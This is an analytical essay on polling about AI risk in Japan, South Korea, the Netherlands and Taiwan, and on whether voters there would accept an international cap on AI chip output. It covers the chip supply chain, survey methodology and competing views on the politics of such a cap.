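# Public opinion on AI risk in Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan

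## The four countries, the chip industry and what polls can show

Companies based in Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan make most of the machines, materials and components needed for advanced AI chips. An AI chip is a processor, with its attached memory, built to train or run large AI models such as those behind ChatGPT. Some people who think such models are dangerous want the world to make fewer of these chips, and an agreement to do so would need the consent of all four governments. Because all four governments answer to voters, whether such an agreement is politically possible depends partly on what those voters think about AI and how much national income they would give up because of it.

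### What each country makes

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, supply about half of the world's wafers. Japanese firms also lead in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that goes on the wafer, and Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that apply and develop it. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it.

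In Taiwan, TSMC uses ASML's machines to make most of the leading AI processors, including those Nvidia designs. These processors are of little use without very fast memory beside them. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of that memory, known as high-bandwidth memory, by stacking memory chips and running wires down through the stack. The American company Micron is the other large supplier. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a single base, a step called advanced packaging.

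A limit on finished chips would first affect Taiwan and South Korea, where the factories are. The Netherlands and Japan matter because a country outside the agreement would need their machines and materials to build its own factories.

The four countries' economic stakes in the chip industry differ a good deal. Integrated circuits made up roughly a third of Taiwan's goods exports in 2024. Semiconductors made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2024 and nearer a quarter in 2025. Chip-making machinery made up around 4% of Japan's exports in 2024. The Dutch stake is mostly in one firm, ASML, whose 2024 sales of €28.3 billion equalled about 2.5% of Dutch gross domestic product. Its contribution to GDP is smaller than that because it buys many parts abroad. These measures are not directly comparable. The export figures also include chips and machines for phones and cars as well as for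 AI, so a limit on AI chips would affect only part of each. That part has probably grown since, at least in Taiwan and South Korea.

An output cap is an agreed limit on how many AI chips manufacturers may make in a given period. Its proponents argue that the most capable models need enormous numbers of chips, that chips are much easier to count than software, and that a slower supply would allow more time to make AI safe. Chipmakers and their suppliers would lose sales, which would hurt their workers and shareholders, and their governments would lose tax revenue. AI companies would pay more per chip, which would make up for some of the chipmakers' lost sales.

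### Worry, trust and two kinds of support

A minister considering a cap needs to know how far the government can go before voters punish it. There are many polls about AI, but almost none of them measure this.

Most polls ask about feelings. A typical measure of worry comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports whether people in 25 countries feel more excited than concerned about the increased use of AI in daily life, more concerned than excited, or equally both. A government can use the answers to gauge the public mood, and to track changes in it if the pollster repeats the question.

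Polls show much less clearly what people have in mind when they answer. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes 48 test interviews that Gallup, another American pollster, held in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Participants mostly talked about chatbots when asked what AI meant to them. In one interview, a South African expressed pride, unease about jobs and fear that the technology would kill people. Feelings also depend on how AI is used. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) found that across 29 countries about six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with an operation by a robot. So a minister should not take "more concerned than excited" to mean fear of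 catastrophic risk, the danger that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Some respondents will mean that, but many will be thinking of their jobs.

Questions about trust tell us a little more about policy views. Pew asked how much people trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. High trust in the home government suggests that voters would be willing to consider a rule it announced. It doesn't show which rule they want, and a Korean or Taiwanese voter might trust the government on AI because it protects the chip industry.

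Costless support is agreement with a policy when the question mentions no trade-off, for instance "Should governments slow down the development of AI?" A low figure is more informative than a high one. If few people back a policy when no trade-off is mentioned, fewer still will back it when they have to give something up, whereas a large majority may or may not remain.

Priced support is agreement after the question states the loss of money, jobs or security that the policy would cause. It comes closest to measuring what the minister wants to know. But respondents don't bear that loss when they answer and haven't heard a campaign by the industry, and their answers depend heavily on the size of the loss the pollster chose, such as 1% or 10% of exports. For Taiwan the loss may also include security, if people think the island's place in the chip trade helps to protect it, and a pollster can't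 easily put a number on that.

None of these questions measures salience, which is how much an issue weighs with voters compared with other issues. People can favour a cap and still base their vote on pensions. GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. But naming AI as a concern is weak evidence that it affects how people vote.

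### Who answers, and how

Pew's 2025 surveys in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea used probability samples, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. This lets statisticians calculate how far a result may differ from the true figure by chance. According to Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025), interviewers dialled random phone numbers and made up to five calls to complete an interview. The South Korean sample was all mobile phones, while landlines made up 30% of the Dutch sample and 25% of the Japanese one. Pew Research Center's *Survey Mode and Sample Design* explains that Pew chooses phone or face-to-face interviews according to local practice. The use of phone interviews in all three countries makes their results easier to compare.

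Most commercial online panels consist of people who signed up to take surveys. The French polling company Ipsos (2025) used its own and partners' panels to interview about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in autumn 2024. A pollster can weight a panel to match the population on age or region, but not on whatever made people join. This matters more than usual in polls about AI. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, so panels probably understate worry a little. Probability samples have a weakness too, because most people don't respond. The cumulative response rate was 3% for the American panel that Pew recruits from random addresses.

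"Don't know" answers can badly distort a comparison. On the question about feelings, 1% of respondents in each of the three countries gave no answer. On the questions about trust, Pew offered "not sure" as a choice, and when asked about the European Union, 37% of Japanese respondents chose it, compared with 24% of South Koreans and 9% of the Dutch. Among all respondents, 68% of the Dutch and 43% of the Japanese trust the EU on AI. Among those who gave an opinion, the figures are 75% and 67%, so most of the gap was due to Japanese uncertainty.

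The middle option raises a similar problem. Cross-cultural psychologists have reported since the 1990s that respondents in Japan and some other East Asian countries choose the midpoint of a scale more often than North Americans do. In Pew's 2025 survey, 61% of respondents in South Korea and 55% in Japan chose "equally concerned and excited", the two highest shares among the 25 countries. They could have chosen it out of habit or because they had mixed feelings. Germany came third with 53%, which doesn't fit a purely East Asian habit. Gallup's interviewers also encountered mixed feelings when they asked people to choose between hopeful and worried. One Indian participant said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup ended up asking a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling.

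Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that worded their questions about AI differently. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it and only 9% were mainly positive. The percentages varied with the wording, but in all five surveys more people were negative than positive. The direction of opinion is less certain across countries. In the same week of September 2026, Pew and Gallup each published a 37-country survey, Pew's under a headline about job losses and Gallup's under one about optimism.

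### A six-point gap

In Pew's 2025 survey 34% of Dutch adults and 28% of Japanese adults were more concerned than excited. Are the Dutch really more worried?

Pew interviewed 1,000 people in the Netherlands and 1,006 in Japan. The sampling variance of a percentage is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share and *n* the number of interviews. For a difference between two separate samples the variances add up, and 1.96 times the square root of the sum gives the 95% margin of error:

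$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{1000} + \frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{1006}} \approx 0.040$$

So the gap is six points, give or take 4.0, if every interview counts equally. But Pew Research Center weights its interviews to make the sample match the population, which raises the variance by a factor called the design effect. Pew gives a design effect of 1.58 for the Netherlands and 1.47 for Japan, so the 1,000 Dutch interviews are about as informative as 633 unweighted ones. Multiplying each variance by its design effect widens the margin to 5.0 points, and the true gap plausibly lies anywhere between one point and eleven.

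That is enough to say that the Dutch figure is probably higher, but not much more. Pew also rounds its percentages, so the measured gap could be as small as five points, right at the edge of the margin. The relevant margin is the one on the difference itself, rather than the separate margins for the Netherlands (3.9 points) and Japan (3.7 points). The two countries' separate ranges overlap, which people often wrongly take to mean that there is no difference.

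The arithmetic accounts only for chance, and the Japanese may also lean towards middle answers. One crude correction is to look only at people who took a side. Of those, 68% of the Dutch and 64% of the Japanese were mainly concerned, a gap of about four points with a margin of error of 7.5, so the survey can no longer detect a difference. This correction discards everyone with truly mixed feelings, but a ranking of these two countries by worry clearly shouldn't carry much weight. Another reason for caution is that Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries explained only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI. The rest was disagreement among people in the same country.

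### Which surveys cover which countries

Pew's 2025 survey left out Taiwan, and so did the 2026 edition of the Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly poll that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses alongside Pew's data to track global opinion. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 countries in Pew's spring 2026 survey, including Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea but not Taiwan. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike and colleagues, 2026) reports AI results from 37 countries, almost certainly the same 36 plus the United States. The sample sizes are consistent with this, since Schulman and colleagues count 42,151 people outside the United States and The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) gives a total of more than 50,000.

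Gallup's coverage may improve, as it set out to ask its AI questions in more than 140 countries during 2026. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes the first release, which covers 37 countries. The International Social Survey Programme, a long-running collaboration of research institutes, included Japan and South Korea in its 2024 module on digital life. Taiwan and the Netherlands have taken part in earlier rounds, but members don't field every module.

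| Survey | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google/Ipsos, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| International Social Survey Programme, 2024 | Unconfirmed | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Pew, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pew, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public First, June 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gallup, first 2026 release | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

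Taiwan has the most to lose from a cap, but it is the country international pollsters most often skip. Evidence about its public therefore has to come mainly from Taiwanese surveys. These use their own wording and samples, so readers can't subtract their percentages from Dutch or Japanese figures as in the example above.

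## Three views of whether voters would allow costly limits

Voters in the four countries might let their governments agree to an output cap, since most people want AI regulated. They might block it, since chips bring in so much money. Or they might have little say, because ministers, companies and allies settle chip policy among themselves. Hardly anyone has argued for any of these views across all four countries, so this section has to draw partly on work about other countries and other policies. There is some debate in the Netherlands, mostly about which customers ASML should supply and hardly at all about how many chips the world should make.

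### Voters would permit a cap

Optimists can argue that a government could sign an international cap without fearing the next election. In their view, most people want AI rules that put safety ahead of faster progress, and few like the technology enough to mind a slowdown. More people are hearing about catastrophic risk, and those who know of it tend to support strong measures. A cap would cost money, but if every producing country accepted the same limit, none would lose business to the others and voters would think it fair.

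The best evidence for the claim about safety comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed about 14,000 people in seven countries. They showed respondents pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, with features varied at random, and asked which they preferred. Respondents chose proposals meant to protect people's safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals meant to promote innovation. They also preferred international rules to national ones, but that effect was only about a quarter as large. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that rules are more likely to last politically if they prioritize safety and are coordinated internationally. This is close to the claim that voters would accept a cap, but the survey covered none of the four countries and the proposals didn't state what the rules would cost.

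The claim that few people love AI without reservation is easier to support. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, a minority of people in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands were mainly excited about AI.

The claim about awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group in Amsterdam. It asks samples of 300 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. According to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk), the share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The group argues that awareness makes regulation significantly more likely, and reports that aware people often support measures as strong as a government-mandated pause. But those people may already have been more willing to support a pause, so it is unclear whether telling everyone else about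 the risk would win the same support.

Other campaigners also argue from polls. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of American adults want strong regulation. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% of Britons want to stop the quick development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), adds that the chip supply chain lies mostly in like-minded democracies, and that the missing pieces are recognition of the danger and the political will to act. The essay names TSMC and ASML but doesn't discuss what Taiwan or the Netherlands would lose. PauseAI campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. The public polls in its *Polls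 & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* are all American, British or German, so they don't cover Taiwan or the Netherlands either.

The optimists' argument depends most on voters accepting a limit more readily when other countries share it. Campaigners want an agreement because, according to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, the economic incentives are too strong for any country to stop alone, and one that did would fall behind. Evidence that voters care what other countries do comes from climate policy. In *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a carbon tax. About 53% approved if their own country acted alone, and 59% if other major economies also adopted one. The increase almost vanished among respondents who had read that the tax would prevent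 only a little of the damage from climate change. So voters might care whether other countries join a chip cap only if they believe the cap would work.

Voters would also have to be willing to give something up. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) found that 73% of South Koreans but only 34% of Japanese thought their country should cooperate on global challenges even if it meant compromising on national interests.

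A carbon tax is an imperfect parallel, because every country that joins has to pay it. With a chip cap, the few countries that make the chips and machines would bear most of the lost sales, however many countries signed. A common limit would stop those countries from taking each other's customers, but it wouldn't replace the lost sales. One answer is to compensate the companies. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, the AI researcher David Krueger suggests that governments could buy them out as part of an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips. If countries that don't make chips helped to pay, voters in those that do would have less reason to object.

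Dutch campaigners have taken a version of the argument to their government. In December 2025 PauseAI (2025) gathered about 25 people in Amsterdam to demand that ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence and submit to independent checks. In July 2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, proposed in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that develop AI safely and under democratic control. Van Gerven (2026), an editor at the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, replied in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*. He agreed that their concerns were justified but argued that only international agreements could meaningfully limit AI.

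Voters may be less willing to accept a cap than regulation in general. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, a majority favored measures to make AI safe to deploy over both an outright ban and leaving the industry alone. A cap is somewhere between a safeguard and a ban, and support for it might depend a lot on which of the two voters considered it to be.

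### Voters would block a cap

Pessimists can accept most of these poll results. They would say that people do want rules, but mainly because they worry about jobs and fraud, and a cap on chips looks like an odd remedy for fraud. Lower exports, falling share prices and job losses in the towns around the factories would be much easier to see than the benefits. In Taiwan and South Korea, voters might also think their country was giving up something that keeps it safe. Once the industry and the opposition parties had spelled this out, the support people express when no costs are mentioned would shrink to a minority.

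No politician or scholar in the four countries seems to have made this whole argument about an output cap, but most of its parts have defenders. Even campaigners accept that catastrophic risk does not motivate most people. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Observatory conceded that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction, rather than job loss, was still unlikely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners need to mobilise at least some groups of the public, but warns that there are barriers to using messages about existential risk to do so.

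People who see AI as dangerous may not want their own country to have less of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that people who saw greater risks from AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to its hypothesis. This is only a correlation, but perhaps people want their own side to have a technology they think is dangerous. If so, fear of AI could even strengthen support for the chip industry in Taiwan and South Korea, which both have hostile neighbours.

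There is better evidence for the claim that support falls as the price rises. In a second experiment, Bechtel and colleagues varied the monthly cost of climate policy to households. Support fell by 17 percentage points when they raised the cost from a low level (for example, €39 in Germany) to a high one (€154). That is nearly three times the six points that joint action added in the carbon-tax experiment, although the two designs differ too much for an exact comparison. Joint action also did little to ease people's worries about job losses. In an American survey about paying for vaccination worldwide, *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* found that people were 18 percentage points less likely to choose an agreement that cost $20 per household than one that cost $1.

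People may also care about costs to their own industry. Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017) argue in *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods* that such costs help explain who supports climate policy. Chip workers and their families are a small part of any electorate, so voters would block a cap only if many people outside the chip industry felt they had a stake in it too.

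That seems plausible in Taiwan and South Korea. The Taipei Times reported that Taiwan's stock market, then worth nearly $4.3 trillion, had overtaken Britain's, and that South Korea's was close to doing the same. The rise was largely due to three companies that make essential hardware for AI, including TSMC. A country's position in the AI industry may affect what its people want from regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans and Chinese, unlike respondents in the other five countries, did not prefer international rules to national ones, and compared this with trade policy, where people's preferences reflect how competitive their country is. Taiwan and South Korea don't lead in AI models, but they profit greatly from the hardware, so their voters might also be wary of international limits.

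Taiwan has a further reason for caution, which is the idea of a "silicon shield". On this view, other countries would help defend the island, or China would hesitate to attack it, because so much of the world needs its chips. A cap might not weaken the shield, since a world allowed fewer AI chips would still need Taiwan to make them.

The Dutch material is closer to everyday politics, though it concerns sales to China and to particular customers. In December 2022 the economy minister, Micky Adriaansens, defended trade with China as "a boost to innovation and trade which is fundamental to Europe" (Fortune, 2023). The Dutch researchers van der Lugt and van der Putten warned in *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* that without companies such as ASML the European Union would struggle to act independently. Clingendael, a Dutch foreign-policy institute, has reported the argument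 that looser export rules would help ASML win more of the Chinese market. When some ASML employees objected to Elon Musk's presence at a company event, the opinion magazine Wynia's Week called the objections absurd in *Elon Musk cancelen is van de zotte* (2026) and claimed that Musk could do more for ASML's success than the Dutch government could.

All of these people treat ASML's commercial strength as a national interest, and they would probably view a cap in the same way. But they are prominent figures, and ordinary Dutch voters may care less. The size of the cap also matters, because a limit close to current output would mainly reduce the industry's future growth, which voters may forgive more easily than the closure of a factory.

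### Voters would not decide

A third group of sources suggests that voters would have little influence. Chip policy is technical, few people follow it, and governments can negotiate it in private. Ministries already have legal powers over exports, and pressure from allies may leave them little choice about using those powers. Public opinion would then stop a government from putting large numbers of people out of work for long, but would otherwise leave it largely free to act.

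Voters can't easily punish a policy that they haven't heard about. The main example is the agreement of January 2023, in which the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting China's access to chipmaking technology. The countries didn't announce it because it was so sensitive, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*. Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, told a press conference that the government chose to communicate about the matter "in a very limited way" (Fortune, 2023). Some officials thought even "deal" was too strong a word and preferred "understanding", according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.

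*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives a reason to expect more of this secrecy. When governments come to treat an issue as a threat to the country's existence, a process scholars call securitisation, fewer people make the decisions, with less debate and disclosure than usual. If governments justified a cap by catastrophic risk, it would be an obvious candidate for securitisation.

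The United States strongly influences its allies' decisions. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes an American bill, the MATCH Act, under which foreign companies that ignored restrictions on business with China could lose access to American parts, software or customers. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI supply chains, by signing a declaration that IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* describes as non-binding. Krueger, who wants an end to advanced chip production, thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to get other countries to join. If so, Dutch or Taiwanese opinion would matter much less than American opinion.

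The allies have some leverage. A 2026 commentary from the MIT Center for International Studies argues that American chip controls depend on suppliers in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. But *Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that nobody has tested how much influence over the great powers such countries can gain from their place in the supply chain.

Nobody seems to have applied this line of thought to an output cap either. Unlike the precedents, export controls that restrict sales to particular customers, mostly Chinese ones, a cap would restrict sales to everyone and would soon be visible in company results and tax revenue. The law could also be an obstacle. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* examines the powers that allied governments have over exports of chips and related technology. A government that can refuse an export licence can't necessarily limit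 how much a factory produces for customers at home and abroad. It might need a new law, and a parliamentary debate would be hard to keep quiet.

Ministers might not choose a cap even if they could decide without voters. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. If senior officials think like them, a cap might have less support in the ministries than among the public.

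### The questions that divide them

Support for a cap may depend partly on what people fear. A cap makes the most sense to voters who fear catastrophic risk. Fear of job losses could raise or lower support, because a cap might protect office workers by slowing AI but eliminate jobs in the chip industry. People who fear fraud have a reason to want regulation, but little reason to want fewer chips.

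It also matters whom people trust to act. A review by Brookings, an American think tank, concludes that people broadly support regulating AI but trust neither technology companies nor governments to do it effectively on their own. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI, so distrust needn't stop people from wanting rules. A cap may need more trust than most rules, though, because voters would have to believe that both their own government and foreign ones would keep to it.

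The optimists are right only if a majority still supports a cap, or there is at least no strong opposition, after people learn what it would cost them. The pessimists are right only if support collapses at a cost that a real cap might plausibly impose.

Attachment to the chip industry would defeat a cap only if it were strong enough to change votes well beyond the towns that depend on the factories. Pride alone would not be enough, since someone may be proud of TSMC or Samsung and still accept slower growth for the industry.

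Whether public opinion affects policy at all may differ between countries. Dutch ministers could perhaps restrict ASML further without most voters noticing. Taiwanese voters would be much more likely to notice a cap on TSMC, because their economy depends far more on chips.

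## Worry about AI in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Of the three publics that international pollsters survey regularly, the Dutch are the most uneasy about AI and South Koreans are the most enthusiastic. That order largely holds for questions about daily life or AI products, but not for questions about jobs, where South Koreans are about as pessimistic as anyone in the world. How much people worry and what they worry about both matter for an output cap, because optimists about a cap need voters to be worried, and pessimists think voters are worried about the wrong things.

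### Daily life and AI products

Between January and April 2025, Pew asked people in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands about AI in daily life. Poushter and colleagues found that only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, the lowest share of the 25 countries surveyed. South Korea and Israel were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

In March and April 2026, Ipsos asked online panels for its AI Monitor about products and services that use AI, a slightly different subject from Pew's. Respondents could agree separately that these made them nervous and that these made them excited, while Pew's respondents had to choose.

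| Share of adults (%) | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, 2025) | 34 | 28 | 16 |
| Equally concerned and excited (Pew, 2025) | 48 | 55 | 61 |
| More excited than concerned (Pew, 2025) | 16 | 16 | 22 |
| AI products make me nervous (Ipsos, 2026) | 47 | 31 | 40 |
| AI products make me excited (Ipsos, 2026) | 34 | 47 | 74 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2026) | 38 | 50 | 67 |

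South Koreans were much less likely than the Japanese to be mainly concerned in Pew's survey, but more likely to be nervous in Ipsos's. If you subtract the worried share from the excited share, South Korea comes first in both surveys (+6 points in Pew's and +34 in Ipsos's), Japan second (−12 and +16) and the Netherlands last (−18 and −13). The answers about benefits and drawbacks follow the same order.

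In the Ipsos survey, 74% of South Korean respondents were excited and 40% were nervous, so at least 14% were both. In Japan the two shares add up to 78%, so at least 22% of respondents agreed with neither statement, as did at least 19% in the Netherlands.

Many of the people who gave Pew's middle answer, that they were equally concerned and excited, probably had weak feelings about AI rather than mixed ones. In Japan 55% gave that answer, but at most 31% can have told Ipsos that they were both nervous and excited, because only 31% said they were nervous. The same is true of the Netherlands (48% against at most 34%) and South Korea (61% against at most 40%). The comparison is rough, because Pew and Ipsos interviewed different people a year apart and used different words. Still, campaigners would be wrong to count everyone in the middle as half-persuaded of the danger.

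Gallup's 37-country survey of September 2026 gives a more positive picture than Pew's. Diego-Rosell reports that optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries, although people in Western countries expressed high levels of worry. Part of the difference may come from the survey design. If Gallup asked about hope and worry separately, a person who felt both would have counted toward both totals, whereas Pew's survey would have put that person in a middle category. The divide Gallup found between Western countries and others fits the gap between the Netherlands and Japan and South Korea in the other polls.

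### Jobs and inequality

In its 2026 survey, published on 17 September (Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert), Pew asked people how AI would affect the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that 76% of South Koreans expected fewer jobs, tied with Australia for the highest share of any country surveyed. The median across the 37 countries was 46%, with 9% expecting more jobs, 13% little difference and 25% unsure.

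Press accounts put the share of Japanese respondents who expected fewer jobs at 49%, close to the median. Part of the gap between Japan and South Korea may exist because more Japanese respondents were unsure, as with the questions about trust in the European Union. If a quarter of Japanese respondents were unsure, as in the median country, then about two-thirds of those with an opinion expected fewer jobs. That is still well below the South Korean share, which must be at least 76% of those with an opinion.

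The share of Dutch people who expect job losses is probably 60% or lower. A Russian summary of the results, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), lists the seven countries where people most often expected job losses, ending with France at 60%, and the Netherlands isn't among them. But pessimists almost certainly outnumber optimists there too, because they did in all 37 countries except Nigeria, Thailand and the Philippines.

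According to АПН, South Koreans were also the most likely to think that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor (54%), ahead of Australians (52%) and Americans (46%). Canada was fifth on its list at 41%, so the Dutch and Japanese shares should be no higher. In most countries, fewer than one person in ten thought AI would narrow the gap.

People who expect AI to leave fewer jobs aren't necessarily worried about it. They may welcome it, or not care because they will have retired. The International Social Survey Programme asked more directly how worried people were that machines, computer programmes and AI would take over many human jobs in the next ten years, with five answers from "very worried" to "not at all worried". Bautista and colleagues counted the top two answers as worried. The worried share ranged from roughly 43% in Finland to roughly 82% in the Philippines, with an average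 of about 60%.

This survey is especially useful because all four chip-producing countries took part. It is the best evidence that worry about jobs is common in Taiwan as well, though many countries are close to the average and Bautista and colleagues warn against ranking them precisely. One weakness is that institutes collected the answers at various times between late 2022 and early 2026. AI changed so much over those years that part of any difference between two countries could be due to when each was surveyed.

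Bautista and colleagues' finding that only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes lies between countries is easy to misread as meaning that countries hardly differ. They estimated it with a multilevel logistic model, which treats each country as having its own baseline tendency to be worried. The share of variation between countries is conventionally

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \pi^2/3}$$

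where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those baselines on the model's log-odds scale and $\pi^2/3$, about 3.29, stands for the variation among individuals. If $\rho$ is 0.05, then $\sigma$ is about 0.42. Starting from an average of 60%, a country one standard deviation above it would have about 69% of people worried, and a country one standard deviation below it about 50%. So a national difference of almost 20 points is quite compatible with a figure of 5%. Knowing that someone is Dutch tells you little about whether that person is worried. In a vote, however, 20 points would matter enormously.

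### South Korea's mixture of excitement and pessimism

According to АПН, South Korea was among the countries where more people were excited than concerned about AI in 2026, with 21% mainly excited. If that is right, no more than 21% were mainly concerned, while 76% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. At least 55% of South Koreans must therefore have expected fewer jobs without being mainly concerned about AI.

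TechSpot names Israel as the only country where the excited outnumbered the concerned, which seems to contradict the Russian account. Both could be right if Pew counted only the leads that were too large to be chance. When two shares *a* and *b* come from the same sample of *n* people, the margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{a + b - (a-b)^2}{n}}$$

With 21% excited, 18% concerned and 1,000 interviews, the margin of error on the difference is 3.9 points, or about 4.7 after an allowance for weighting like the one Pew made for Japan. A three-point lead would be within that margin. South Korea's six-point lead in 2025 was just large enough to exceed it. Either way, only a small group was mainly concerned.

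The simplest explanation for the mixed answers is that people respond as consumers when asked about products and as workers when asked about jobs. A translation app or a better phone is useful today, while job losses over 20 years are distant, may fall on somebody else, and will probably happen whether or not the respondent uses the app. The social survey supports this reading. Japanese and South Korean respondents were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery, so their ease with the technology isn't just a result of Ipsos using online panels.

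Even before ChatGPT, people were more positive about AI in general than about the automation of jobs. In late 2019 and early 2020, Pew asked people in 20 places whether AI had been good for society. In South Korea 69% said it had, as did 66% in Taiwan and 65% in Japan (World Economic Forum, 2020). Opinion was more divided on robots that automate human jobs, which a median of 48% across all 20 places called a good thing and 42% a bad one.

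Knowing more about AI may make people both more excited and more worried about it. In 2025, 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. TechSpot reports that people with high awareness of AI were also more concerned about its effect on jobs. If that holds within South Korea, well-informed people there would be adding to both the excitement and the concern.

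Some of the 76% may not see fewer jobs as bad news. South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world and will have far fewer workers in 20 years, so machines could fill jobs that would otherwise stay vacant. I give this explanation less weight because South Koreans were the most pessimistic of the 37 publics about inequality, which suggests that many of them expect some people to lose out.

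### Why the three publics differ

Familiarity with AI explains the national differences poorly, even though it is associated with excitement in many countries. In 2025, only 21% of South Koreans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 46% of the Dutch and 53% of the Japanese. Another 21% of South Koreans had heard nothing. If South Koreans had heard as much as the Japanese, and people at each level of awareness had stayed as excited as they were, about 29% of South Koreans would have been mainly excited instead of 22%, so adjusting for awareness makes South Korea look more unusual.

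OpenAI said in May 2025 that South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. A minority could be using AI heavily while awareness remains low among everyone else, especially as awareness there depends so strongly on age. Among South Koreans under 35, 52% had heard a lot about AI, compared with only 6% of those aged 50 or over. Use may explain why some South Koreans are enthusiastic, but it can't easily explain why so few of the others are mainly concerned.

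Age mattered more in Japan and the Netherlands, where people aged 50 or over were much more likely than younger adults to be mainly concerned about AI.

| More concerned than excited, 2025 (%) | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14 | 16 | 38 |
| Netherlands | 26 | 23 | 41 |

Pew found no significant age gap in concern in South Korea, but it could have missed a small one because so few people in the sample were concerned.

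Ageing can't explain why the Dutch are more concerned than the Japanese, because Japan has the older population. People aged 50 or over make up nearly 60% of Japanese adults and about half of Dutch adults. Weighting the Dutch age groups to match Japan's would raise Dutch concern by about a percentage point, slightly widening the gap. Similar shares of older people in the two countries were mainly concerned (38% and 41%), but Dutch people under 35 were almost twice as likely to be mainly concerned as Japanese people of the same age.

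That may be changing, as АПН reports that the recent growth in concern has come from young people, especially in Japan, Poland, Sweden, Brazil and Australia. Young Japanese started from a very low level, so they could become much more worried and still be less worried than older people. In 2025, 77% of them had already heard a lot about AI. Worry about jobs is a plausible reason for the change, because Pew found in 2026 that young people in a number of countries were the most likely to expect job losses, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

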